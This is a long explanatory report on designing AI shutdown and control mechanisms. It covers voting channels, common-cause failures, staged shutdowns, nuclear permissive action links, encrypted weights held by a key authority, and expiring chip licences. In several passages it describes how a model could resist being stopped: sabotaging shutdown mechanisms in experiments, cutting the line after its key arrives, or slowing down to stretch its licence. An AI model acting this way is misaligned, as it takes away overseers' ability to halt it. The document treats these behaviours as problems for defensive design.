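In an AI facility, the barrier around the weights should be fail-secure, so a network gate that loses power should let nothing through. The running copies should normally be fail-safe, which means that they halt when something fails. These settings are compatible if the copies halt on their own, because a stopped model behind a closed barrier threatens neither the company's secrets nor the public. They conflict if stopping the copies requires a message from outside, because a failed encryption device of the kind in the SL5 draft would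 block that message too. A designer could have the copies halt whenever messages stop arriving, but then every broken line would cause a false stop.

Stopping a model can also cause harm. Suppose the model in the example helps a hospital monitor its patients and a power company balance its grid. Stopping it at the wrong moment could injure people with no connection to the AI company. Feaver worried about features that would make a nuclear force "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe", and a hospital that has lost its monitoring is in much the same position.

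Perez imagines a harder case, in which an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent would not restore the water immediately, because the plants need days to recover, and the population has no other supply. Some countries depend this heavily on desalination, and in early September 2026 a cyanobacteria bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

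The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez objects that the law doesn't define one. An AI company can't settle this alone when others depend on its model. A hospital, for example, has to say how long it can manage without the model and what would take over. The company could keep an older, better understood model ready for such customers, or require them to keep staff and equipment that can work without AI. If nobody has arranged a fallback, overseers will hesitate to order a shutdown for fear of stopping the model wrongly, and may fail to stop it when they should.

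### How voting rules trade one error for the other

Industrial engineers control both errors by having several channels vote on whether to stop. A channel is one complete means of detecting danger and signaling for a stop, such as a pressure sensor with its wiring. In an AI facility, it might be a monitoring program or a person with a button. Under a k-of-n rule, the system stops when at least k of the n channels vote to stop.

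Suppose each channel misses a real demand with probability p, calls for a stop wrongly with probability q, and errs independently of the others. A failure to stop occurs when fewer than k channels respond to a real demand:

P(failure to stop) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − p)ʲ pⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

A false stop occurs when at least k channels vote to stop although nothing is wrong:

P(false stop) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

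Here j is the number of channels that vote to stop, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j channels out of n.

Assume that each channel independently misses a needed stop with probability p = 0.1 and signals a false one with probability q = 0.01. A one-of-two system fails to stop only if both channels miss (0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent), and it stops falsely if either channel gives a false signal (1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 percent). A two-of-two system fails to stop if either channel misses (1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent), and it stops falsely only if both give false signals (0.01 percent). A two-of-three system fails to stop if at least two channels miss (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent).

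| Rule | Failure to stop | False stop | Silent channels it can tolerate | Wrongly voting channels it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| One-of-two | 1% | 1.99% | 1 | 0 |
| Two-of-two | 19% | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |
| One-of-three | 0.1% | 2.97% | 2 | 0 |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 1 | 1 |
| Three-of-three | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 0 | 2 |
| Three-of-five | 0.86% | 0.001% | 2 | 2 |

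The last two columns use a result from Lundteigen and Rausand. A k-of-n system still stops when needed if n − k channels are dead, and still avoids a false stop if k − 1 channels wrongly vote to stop. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so for a fixed number of channels, raising k by one lets the system tolerate one more wrong vote but one fewer dead channel.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) illustrates the trade-off with a pipe that has two shutdown valves, one after the other. Either valve can cut the flow in an emergency, but can also cut it by closing when it shouldn't.

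Adding or improving channels can reduce both errors at once. Two-of-three voting makes both errors less likely than a single channel does, which is why the trade magazine PTQ (2024) presents it as the solution for plants that want to avoid both missed and false trips. It requires a third set of equipment or a third person on duty.

How often each error happens depends on how often it can occur, as well as on the percentages. A real demand may come once in ten years, while a channel can trip wrongly at any time. Suppose q is the chance that a channel trips wrongly in a given week. A one-of-two system then has about one false stop a year, and a two-of-three system has one in about 65 years. With one real demand per decade, the one-of-two system misses an average of 0.001 demands a year and the two-of-three system misses 0.0028. The extra false stops of the one-of-two system are worth accepting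 only if a missed stop is more than about 570 times as bad as a false one.

Ordinary data-centre outages give a rough idea of what a false stop would cost. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) cites a report in which one in five respondents put the cost of their latest significant outage above $1 million. At $1 million per false stop, the one-of-two rule would be worth using if a missed stop cost more than about $570 million. A missed stop might well cost more than that if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if it only made errors in invoices.

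### When channels fail together

All these figures hold only if channels fail independently, and real channels often don't. Two sensors may freeze in the same cold spell, or the same technician may calibrate both badly. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such shared causes can cancel the benefit of spare equipment.

The usual model assigns a share β of each channel's failures to causes that hit every channel at once. If β and p are both 0.1, two channels both miss from a shared cause with probability 0.01 and by coincidence with probability 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.0081. The failure rate of the one-of-two system is therefore about 1.8 percent, rather than the 1 percent it would be if the channels were independent. Adding a third channel lowers the rate to about 1.1 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent expected with independent channels. More channels of the same kind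 cannot reduce it below 1 percent.

The safety consultancy exida points out that shared causes have the opposite effect on two-of-two systems. Failures to stop fall slightly, from 19 to 18 percent, because some misses that would have happened separately now coincide. False stops become much more likely, rising from 0.01 to about 0.11 percent if a tenth of the wrong votes to stop also have a shared cause.

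Ye's formula gives the frequency of false trips. For a two-of-three system it is 6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ, where λ is the number of false trips per channel per year and T is the repair time in years. If each channel trips wrongly once in ten years, repairs take three days and β is again one tenth, independent false trips coincide and cause a false stop about once in 2,500 years, while shared causes produce one every hundred years. An engineer who wants fewer false stops should therefore look for what the channels have in common before adding more channels.

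A tenth is slightly below the values of β recommended by Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values between 11 and 20 percent, depending on the equipment, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent. For shutdown valves, they recommended 12 percent instead of 5. The installations varied a lot, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment.

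Stop equipment also fails often enough to matter. *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Goff, 2016) reports about 180 failures in seven years among the valves that isolate British offshore platforms from their pipelines. The count includes failures that staff found during tests.

Software written by different people has the same weakness. In the 1980s Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same missile-defence program without consulting one another. The researchers ran the programs on a million test cases and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program, apparently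 because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

AI-written programs also tend to fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from twelve AI models on 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30 percent of what independent failures would have allowed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, found that the more accurate ones tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. A company that uses three AI monitors as its three channels should therefore not rely on the two-of-three row of the table.

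The independence assumption is even weaker when there is an attacker. Failures in the β model are accidental, but an attacker searches for whatever the channels share, such as a software library, a signing key, or an administrator with access to every machine. An attacker who controls one of these can make all the channels fail together, however reliable each one is against ordinary faults. The attacker can also disable the stop path just before doing something that calls for a stop. Records of past breakdowns are of little use for estimating the chance of such an attack.

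The best available defence is to use channels that have very little in common. One might be a mechanical switch, another a monitoring program from a different supplier on its own hardware, and the third a person who checks the evidence without seeing the program's conclusion. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers already look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them.

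### False stops in data centres and process plants

Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, and these buttons have long caused false stops. They date from a 1959 fire at the Pentagon that destroyed three mainframe computers, and they let firefighters cut a room's power quickly. *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) reports figures from two makers of backup power supplies. One recorded 20 incidents involving the buttons between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13 percent of the power-supply failures it saw in that period. The other attributed 26 percent of the failures caused by human error to the buttons, often after a delivery person, cleaner or outside contractor had pressed one.

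Mission Critical Magazine's *Unplanned Outages Still a Challenge for Data Center Professionals* gives a higher figure. In a 2013 survey of 584 Americans who work with data centres, 48 percent named "accidental EPO/human error" as a cause of their unplanned outages. That category includes every kind of human mistake, so the buttons' share must be smaller. A supplier of power equipment sponsored the survey.

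None of these numbers is a rate per building, and all are more than ten years old. According to Equinix, outages in general have become less frequent for five years in a row. People still cause many of them. APMdigest's *Data Center Outage Frequency Decreasing* reports that the share of human-error outages caused by failure to follow procedures rose ten percentage points in 2025 from the year before.

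Many accidental shutdowns happen because of where the power-off button is placed. At a financial institution that managed $3 trillion, a delivery person who wanted to open a door pressed the red power button instead of the grey door button beside it. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure* (2017) describes the same confusion, and notes that the US electrical code has allowed the button to be outside the computer room since 2011. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room where any one of several buttons cuts all the power. Under this one-of-n rule, a single mistaken press shuts down the whole room.

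Sabotage is also a problem. On 15 April 2007, a disgruntled technician pressed the button at the data centre that controls California's electricity grid. Officials said the outage could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours rather than late on a Sunday night.

The data-centre engineer Richard Sawyer, whom Miller quotes, advised operators to "make it accessible, but don't make it easy". He wanted cameras and a cover with an alarm. He also wanted separate buttons for the computers' power, the cooling and the backup supply, an arrangement that limits the effect of any one mistake.

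In process plants, engineers call a false stop a spurious trip. The plant loses production, and the operators then have to restart it, which is dangerous. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* repeats the widely used figure that refineries and petrochemical plants spend less than 10 percent of their time starting up, shutting down or in similar transitions, but have over half of their process safety incidents then. That would make an hour of transition at least nine times as dangerous as an hour of steady running. The data are from 1996, and nobody seems to have updated them. Emerson's *Making Refinery Safety a Top Priority* gives a lower share of 20 to 30 percent, which still implies at least two to four times the danger. Both figures include planned shutdowns, so they measure the risk of stopping and restarting in general.

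False stops can also lead to failures to stop. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it, sometimes permanently. Feaver described a similar "paradox of control" in the military, in which subordinates respond to cumbersome restrictions by finding work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. An attacker could exploit this by tripping a system repeatedly until the staff disconnect the trigger. A company might provoke the same response by making its trigger more sensitive after every missed stop.

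### Staged shutdown

Stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reacting material in check, and Perez explains that a sudden halt can release them all at once. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. Under US workplace law, a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must let the employer wind it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

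A staged shutdown must finish before the danger that triggered it causes damage. Engineers therefore calculate the process safety time, which is the time between a fault and a serious failure. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, proposes using this calculation to build a delay into some automatic shutdowns, especially where shutting down and restarting take a long time. During the delay, the ordinary controls may correct a brief disturbance and avoid a false stop. If the disturbance lasts, the delay must still leave enough time for the whole shutdown sequence.

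An AI system that acts on other computers leaves scheduled tasks and already sent instructions behind when it halts, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. In the example facility, the operators might proceed in this order:

1. Revoke the model's passwords and keys and cut its access to outside tools, so that it cannot begin anything new.
2. Switch the hospital and the power company to their fallbacks.
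3. Cancel scheduled tasks, and complete or reverse half-finished transactions.
4. Save the records that investigators will need, then end the running copies.
5. Cut the power if the copies have not stopped.

Revoking the passwords and keys comes first because a gradual stop gives a resisting model time to act. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 percent of runs. The test situations were artificial, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in normal use. A model's output has an effect only when ordinary software carries it out, so removing that software's permissions limits what the model can do while the operators complete the remaining steps.

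Each added stage is another place where a shutdown can stall. A timer would limit this risk, for example by cutting the power after ten minutes whether or not the earlier steps are complete. The right time limit depends on the incident. If the model is attacking other companies' computers, the operators should probably skip straight to shutting down its running copies. If it is slowly drifting from its task, they may have hours to move its users elsewhere.

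The operators also have to choose how much to stop. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), warns that broader interventions tend to cause more collateral damage, and suggests looking for the least disruptive one that will end the incident. A stolen password may require closing only one account. An agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may justify cutting off a whole data centre, because the operators don't yet know which machines it has reached.

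## Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by higher authority. The United States has fitted such locks since the early 1960s. Several proposals would protect AI models in nearly the same way, by encrypting the weights and having someone else keep the key. This kind of lock acts before a system is running, unlike the shutdowns described so far.

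### The lock inside the weapon

A warhead's detonators need a sudden high-voltage current, which typically comes from capacitors that charge only during arming. In a 1961 memo, the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew described a two-part prototype lock. A decoder deep inside the weapon would interrupt the arming circuits, and the crew would enter the code through a socket near an access door, connected to the decoder by a cable. Without the right code, the circuits would stay open and the capacitors could not charge. Removing the decoder would require taking the bomb apart and putting it back together.

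The government keeps the details of later PALs secret, but the outline is public. The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. A four-digit version let two people each hold half of the number. Electromechanical locks followed, and the codes grew to six digits and then twelve. Later models accept several codes, so one message can unlock a whole group of weapons. Other codes are used for training or to disable the weapon.

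A short code is weak if a thief can keep guessing. A thief who tried a new four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in less than 28 hours. Designers therefore added a limit on wrong attempts, after which the weapon disables itself. With a limit of ten attempts, a thief would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code, a 1 in 100,000 chance with six digits, and a 1 in 100 billion chance with twelve.

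A thief can also try to bypass a lock without finding its code. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) explains that designers recognised this from the start as the harder problem. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on building an indestructible lock and began working on a way to make the weapon useless if anyone interfered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In later models, too many false codes or an attempt to bypass the lock leaves the weapon inoperative until the factory rebuilds it. The study reports a belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code. An admiral had made a weaker claim to Congress in 1976, testifying only that PALs reduce the probability of an unauthorised detonation.

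Accidents need separate protection, because a fire or a crash could send stray current to the detonators without anyone entering a code. American designers enclose the firing circuits in a barrier whose only electrical openings are switches called strong links. One strong link closes only on a specific coded signal from the operator, and another closes only after the weapon moves as it would in an intended flight. Weak links, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, are designed to fail before the strong links in a fire, which should leave the damaged weapon inert. The SL5 draft's tamper response, in which a disturbed chip may erase its keys, follows the same principle.

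Each strong link is supposed to fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. The safety requirement is one in a million, so designers use two links and multiply their failure probabilities. As with voting channels, this is valid only if the links fail independently. The margin was thin in 1961, when a B-52 bomber crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the plane's bombs.

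### Why the United States adopted PALs

The locks were a response to American nuclear weapons on allied soil. In late 1960, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured NATO bases and saw allied pilots in aircraft loaded with live American nuclear weapons. On one German runway, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, and Agnew, who was with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead. At a closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that American custody had been only "token" and that he had feared espionage, sabotage or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country.

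President Kennedy acted in June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered the devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, in American as well as allied hands. An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, set out four possible aims in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
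2. Meet the legal and political requirement of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seizes them.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim at least partly, but that fully achieving the fourth would require further work on weapons that destroy themselves when someone tries to bypass the lock. The first PALs therefore defended against people with little time and few tools, and protection against a well-equipped thief came later.

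Wiesner also noted that any level of command could hold the code. Headquarters could keep it or release it to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would restore the readiness they had before the locks. The locks could therefore impose strict central control or almost none, depending on who had the code.

Some commanders resisted PALs. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that a hurried device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". He expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war and did not want troops to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. This is the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, and the members of Congress who had pushed for PALs shared the worry. At one base they had found that the link to the NATO commander in Paris ran over commercial telephone lines.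 They wanted PALs on weapons that allies had access to, but feared that putting them on weapons aboard American ships would cause obstruction and delay.

The Pentagon also came to see an advantage in PALs. The security researcher Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000* that the army wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where a Soviet advance might overrun them. A lock inside each weapon let commanders take that risk. Some officers had opposed PALs as a restriction, but the locks gave them more freedom in where to put their weapons.

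Installation was slow, even though the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963. In 1974, during a dispute between two NATO members, the U.S. defense secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no PAL and that some commanders in those countries wanted those weapons. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

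### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Minuteman missiles are kept in silos in the United States, where no ally could seize them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locking them until a feasibility report was ready. The underground launch centres later received coded panels. In a 2004 essay, the former launch officer Bruce Blair alleged that the Air Force had set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. When Congress asked for an explanation, the military answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

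Blair (2015) replied with documents. A Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 shows the panel with all eight switches at zero and describes this as the setting "under normal conditions". Its launch checklist has a step for turning a switch to "enable" but none for entering a code. The March 1978 edition has one. According to the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, the command wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty. Because this weakened the two-person rule, it removed the enable code from the launch centres, and from then on the code would arrive with the launch order.

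Since the command had to remove the code in 1977, the crews must have had it until then. The documents therefore support Blair's main point that before 1977 the panel would not have stopped a crew from launching without authority. They are less conclusive about whether the zeros stayed in place during a launch. "Under normal conditions" describes the setting before a launch, so that claim depends on the missing checklist step and on the memories of Blair and other crew members. The motive also comes from Blair. It fits what Lemnitzer had told Congress, but neither the manuals nor the quoted passage of the history gives a reason for the zeros. The military's denial might be literally true if the Air Force did not count eight zeros as a code.

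Bellovin agrees with Blair about the danger but objects to calling this device a PAL, because it controlled the missile rather than the warhead. Someone who detached the warhead would have left the lock behind, whereas a PAL sits inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman missiles, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

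### British procedure instead of codes

Britain's nuclear missiles have no PALs because of the country's "last resort" policy, as the retired rear admiral Gower explains in *United Kingdom* (2019). Britain is small enough that a surprise attack could kill the prime minister and destroy the means of sending an order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a sealed letter to the commander of every missile submarine with instructions for that case. A commander could not carry out those instructions if launching required a code from London, so each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch.

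Britain relies on procedure instead of a lock. Only the prime minister or a nominated deputy may order a launch, and two authenticated operators handle the message at every stage. A commander who believes that Britain has been destroyed must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. The government used to be reluctant to discuss any of this, and in 1995 a minister declined to tell Parliament whether the Trident missiles had PALs (Hansard, 1995). According to the UK Defence Journal, the older bombs for aircraft had no codes either, and crews armed them by turning a key in a simple bicycle-type lock.

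Britain can accept this partly because its weapons are hard to reach. A submarine on patrol hides in the deep ocean, with no foreign troops aboard and little risk of capture. An isolated AI facility faces the same problem when communications fail, but thieves know where it is and want what it contains. British procedure also requires crew members to agree and act before a launch. If a company left the decryption key on a server in its facility, any program with access to that server could start the model without anyone's agreement.

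### Encrypted weights and a separate key holder

The AI equivalent of a PAL stores the weights only in encrypted form and runs them only on hardware that receives a key from a separate authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this "model locking" and suggests a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators as the key holder. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an earlier proposal for AI chips with built-in policy controls, included a requirement to encrypt any weights that leave the chips.

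Chips that can take part in such a scheme are already on sale. Their makers call the technique confidential computing: the hardware isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a distant party can check the hardware before trusting it. In the example facility, with the government agency as key holder, a start might go like this:

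1. The chips boot into a protected state and produce a signed measurement of the software they have loaded. The signature traces back to the chip maker.
2. The agency checks that the chips are genuine and that the software is on its approved list.
3. If it agrees to the start, it sends the key in a form that only those chips can read.
4. The chips decrypt the weights inside their protected area and begin to run the model.

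The protection slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, reports that encrypting the link between the processor and the AI chip slows a small language model by less than 7 percent and a larger one hardly at all.

A thief who copies the encrypted 2-terabyte file cannot use it without the key, and the agency can refuse to let the model start. This arrangement also gives an overseer some power over stolen copies. If the company and the agency destroy every copy of the key, neither the stolen file nor the company's own can ever be decrypted.

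A PAL can limit wrong attempts and ruin the weapon when someone tampers with it. Neither defence works for a file, because a thief can copy the file before attacking it. The file's security therefore depends on the length and secrecy of the key. A computer testing a billion codes per second would get through every twelve-digit PAL code in about 17 minutes. A modern 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to search.

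The cap on outbound data, one of the facility's best protections, holds back large files but not the key. At 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit key would leave in about a quarter of a millisecond. A thief who intercepted one of the encrypted storage devices that carry models between sites under the SL5 draft would need only that key to get the model. The facility therefore has to keep the key inside hardware that uses it but never outputs it.

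The lock also has to be in place before training produces usable weights. A company that trains a model in the ordinary way has unencrypted weights from the beginning and could keep a copy before handing over the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore calls for chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that unencrypted weights never exist outside the chips. The agency would need to check that the company had used such chips, and the paper suggests audits of training sites.

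Some researchers build the lock into the model itself. In *LLA* (2025), a key held in the AI chip determines how the chip shuffles certain intermediate values, and the designers adjust the weights to match. With the wrong key, the model performs badly. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) aims for accuracy close to random guessing without the key. Such a lock resembles a PAL more closely than encryption does, because the weights are useless without the key even after they leave the secure hardware. But it is easier to attack than encryption, because it is made of ordinary arithmetic that an attacker can examine. The PAL designers' distinction between picking a lock and going around it applies here too. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) describes how researchers recovered key information from an earlier design by studying the locked weights and the model's output scores, without reading the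 key itself.

### A model has to be unlocked to work

A warhead can stay locked for decades because, until it is used, it only needs to be available, but a company earns nothing from a locked model. If the example company runs its model around the clock, the weights are always in use and therefore always decrypted somewhere.

The weights are decrypted on the AI chip. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips hold the weights unencrypted in main memory, protected by access controls, because encrypting and decrypting them at every step would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) gives the same account of the older H100 chip but describes its successor, the B100, as encrypting this memory. The disagreement matters to someone who plans to tap the memory chips, but less to the principle, since even a chip with encrypted memory must decrypt the weights to calculate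 with them.

Commercial chips are also weakest against an attacker who has physical possession of the device, whom PALs were eventually able to resist. The SL5 Task Force notes that chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend towards giving up physical resistance in return for speed, which means that whoever operates the building has to be trustworthy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights, do all the computing inside, and accept only a minimal set of commands from outside. This would be much closer to a warhead with a PAL.

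Thieves who extract decrypted weights can use them without keys from the agency, whereas a stolen warhead still contains its lock and cannot be copied. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* similarly notes that revoking the credentials of a device in the field blocks future keys and updates but does not recover weights that have already left the device.

Taalas makes chips with a single model's weights built permanently into the circuits, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). The customer's machine therefore holds no weights file, and a thief would have to take the chip or read the weights out of its circuits. But the factory needs the weights to make the chips, so the risk of file theft moves to the factory. Because the weights cannot be changed, the chips would also be of little use to a company that keeps training its best system.

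### When the key holder is the weak point

Lemnitzer feared that losing contact with headquarters would leave the weapons locked. With an AI model, the effect of losing contact depends on when it happens. If the agency loses contact before the model starts, it cannot send the key and the model stays off, which is a false stop if the hospital in the example was relying on it. If contact fails after the model starts, the chips already have the key and the model keeps running. An attacker, possibly the model itself, could therefore prevent a shutdown by cutting the line after the key arrives. A PAL has the same limit, because its code cannot bring back a missile in flight. War on the Rocks describes PALs as protection for warheads in transit and storage, and American controls in general as concentrating on the period before the president authorises use.

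Someone who threatens the agency's staff, or an official who exceeds their authority, might force the staff to release the key for a model that should stay off, or to withhold the key for a model that people need. New management might also move the keys to a department that never refuses a request, or a government might abolish the agency. The Minuteman panels are a warning, because the command they were meant to restrain also operated them. An AI company that ran its own key server could make a similar choice for innocent reasons, for example by storing the key permanently in the machine room to avoid outages. Spare copies of the key protect against loss and disaster, but each is another copy that a thief could find. Splitting the key among several institutions that must cooperate makes it harder to gain control by coercing or replacing one holder, but it also makes it harder to reach all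 the holders in time.

Even a key holder who is independent, reachable and honest controls only whether the model starts running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that model locking does not prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model, because the laboratory can run it internally. The check in step 2 also helps little, because it records what the chips loaded at the start, not what the model has done since.

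Suppose the company runs 100 copies and restarts each one every 30 days for maintenance, with the restarts spread evenly. If the agency refuses all new keys from today, about 23 copies will have stopped after a week, and the last will run for a month. Even this slow shutdown depends on the chips losing the key when they restart and on the company not postponing maintenance. A PAL for AI can prevent an unauthorised start, but the agency cannot use it to stop copies that already hold the key. To stop those, it would need either a separate stop path or chips that must receive the key again every few minutes.

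## Permission to run that expires

If AI chips needed a fresh authorisation every few minutes or hours, an overseer could also stop copies of a model that are already running. A chip or key server would let the model run only under a valid, signed authorisation with a limit on its use, usually called a licence. To stop the model, the overseer would decline to renew the licence, and the model would halt when the current one ran out.

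When permission to run expires, the system shuts down without having to receive a message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any signal to stop. Expiring permission also removes a loophole in the PAL design, because cutting the line now causes the shutdown instead of preventing it.

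### Silence, presence and permission

If a stop command gets lost, the system keeps running. With an expiring permission, the system stops unless a named authority signs a new licence for particular chips and a limited amount of use. A dead-man's switch, such as the pedal that a train driver has to hold down, similarly stops the machine when the person at the controls collapses or leaves, but it doesn't check who is pressing the pedal or whether the train ought to be moving.

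The more often a licence needs renewing, the less judgement can go into each signature. An official could read a report on the model before approving a daily renewal. Nobody could do this every minute, so the authority's server would approve those requests automatically until someone told it to refuse. That instruction is a kind of stop command, but it is given inside the authority's own offices, where neither the company nor the model should be able to block it. Automatic renewal also removes the dead-man property, because the server would keep approving requests even if every overseer were out of action.

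### From request to halt

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a version in circuit-level detail. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would control some simple but essential operation, such as routing data from one part of the chip to another. An earlier design for existing chips, which Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed, puts the same check in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. If the example facility combined the two, with the government agency issuing the licences, a renewal would go like this:

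1. *The chip makes a request.* Each security block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip collects the nonces and sends them to the agency over the company's network.

2. *The chip proves its identity and state.* It signs a report about itself with a private key that only this chip holds, and the agency checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The report can show that the chip is running approved firmware and cannot go back to an older version without the licence check.

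3. *The agency signs a licence.* The licence names the request it answers and sets an allowance. In the firmware design it is a small file with the chip's identity, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second.

4. *The chip checks the licence.* Each block verifies the signature with the agency's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. It accepts only a licence for its latest nonce, so nobody can reuse an old one. The firmware design prevents reuse differently, by recording the highest licence number used so far and accepting only a higher one.

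5. *The chip counts down and halts.* Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip no longer computes correctly. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the power goes off.

Steps 4 and 5 need no contact with the agency. *Resourced Authority* (2026) makes this separation a design rule. A slow process issues licences over the network, a fast process on the chip meters each use, and no step in answering a request may depend on reaching the authority.

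The blocks in the 2025 design measure work, not time. A licence for one hour at full speed would last ten hours at a tenth of the speed, and an idle chip could keep its allowance for as long as it had power. A model trying to delay its own shutdown could therefore slow down. An overseer who needs a deadline should have the chips count time. Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware design as the closest stand-in for time, and suggested comparing several clocks on the same chip to catch tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for either measure.

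Designers also disagree about what should happen when the permission runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or continue at reduced capacity. Under one RAND scheme, chips would drop to 1 percent of normal performance. That would make an unlicensed chip nearly worthless to a smuggler, but a model running a hundred times more slowly could still send out a password or finish a harmful task overnight.

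A partial slowdown makes more sense as a warning stage. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that shutting down a whole chip also halts harmless work on it and creates a single point of failure. They tested finer controls on a simulated Nvidia A100 chip. Shrinking one of its caches, a small store of fast memory, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading by up to 80 percent. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of writing answers by 80 percent. After a missed renewal, a chip could apply such limits while the operators find out what went wrong, then halt when the licence expires.

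### What exists and what is still on paper

A commercial system already works in roughly this way. NVIDIA sells software that divides one physical chip among several virtual machines, and each machine borrows a licence over the network when it starts. According to NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine that fails to get a licence runs at full capability at first and then gradually slows down. The licences exist to collect fees, so the system does not have to withstand a determined attacker, but it shows how ordinary administration can cause false stops. If virtual machines crash without returning their licences, the server counts those licences as taken for seven days and may run out. NVIDIA (2025) recommends a shorter borrowing period.

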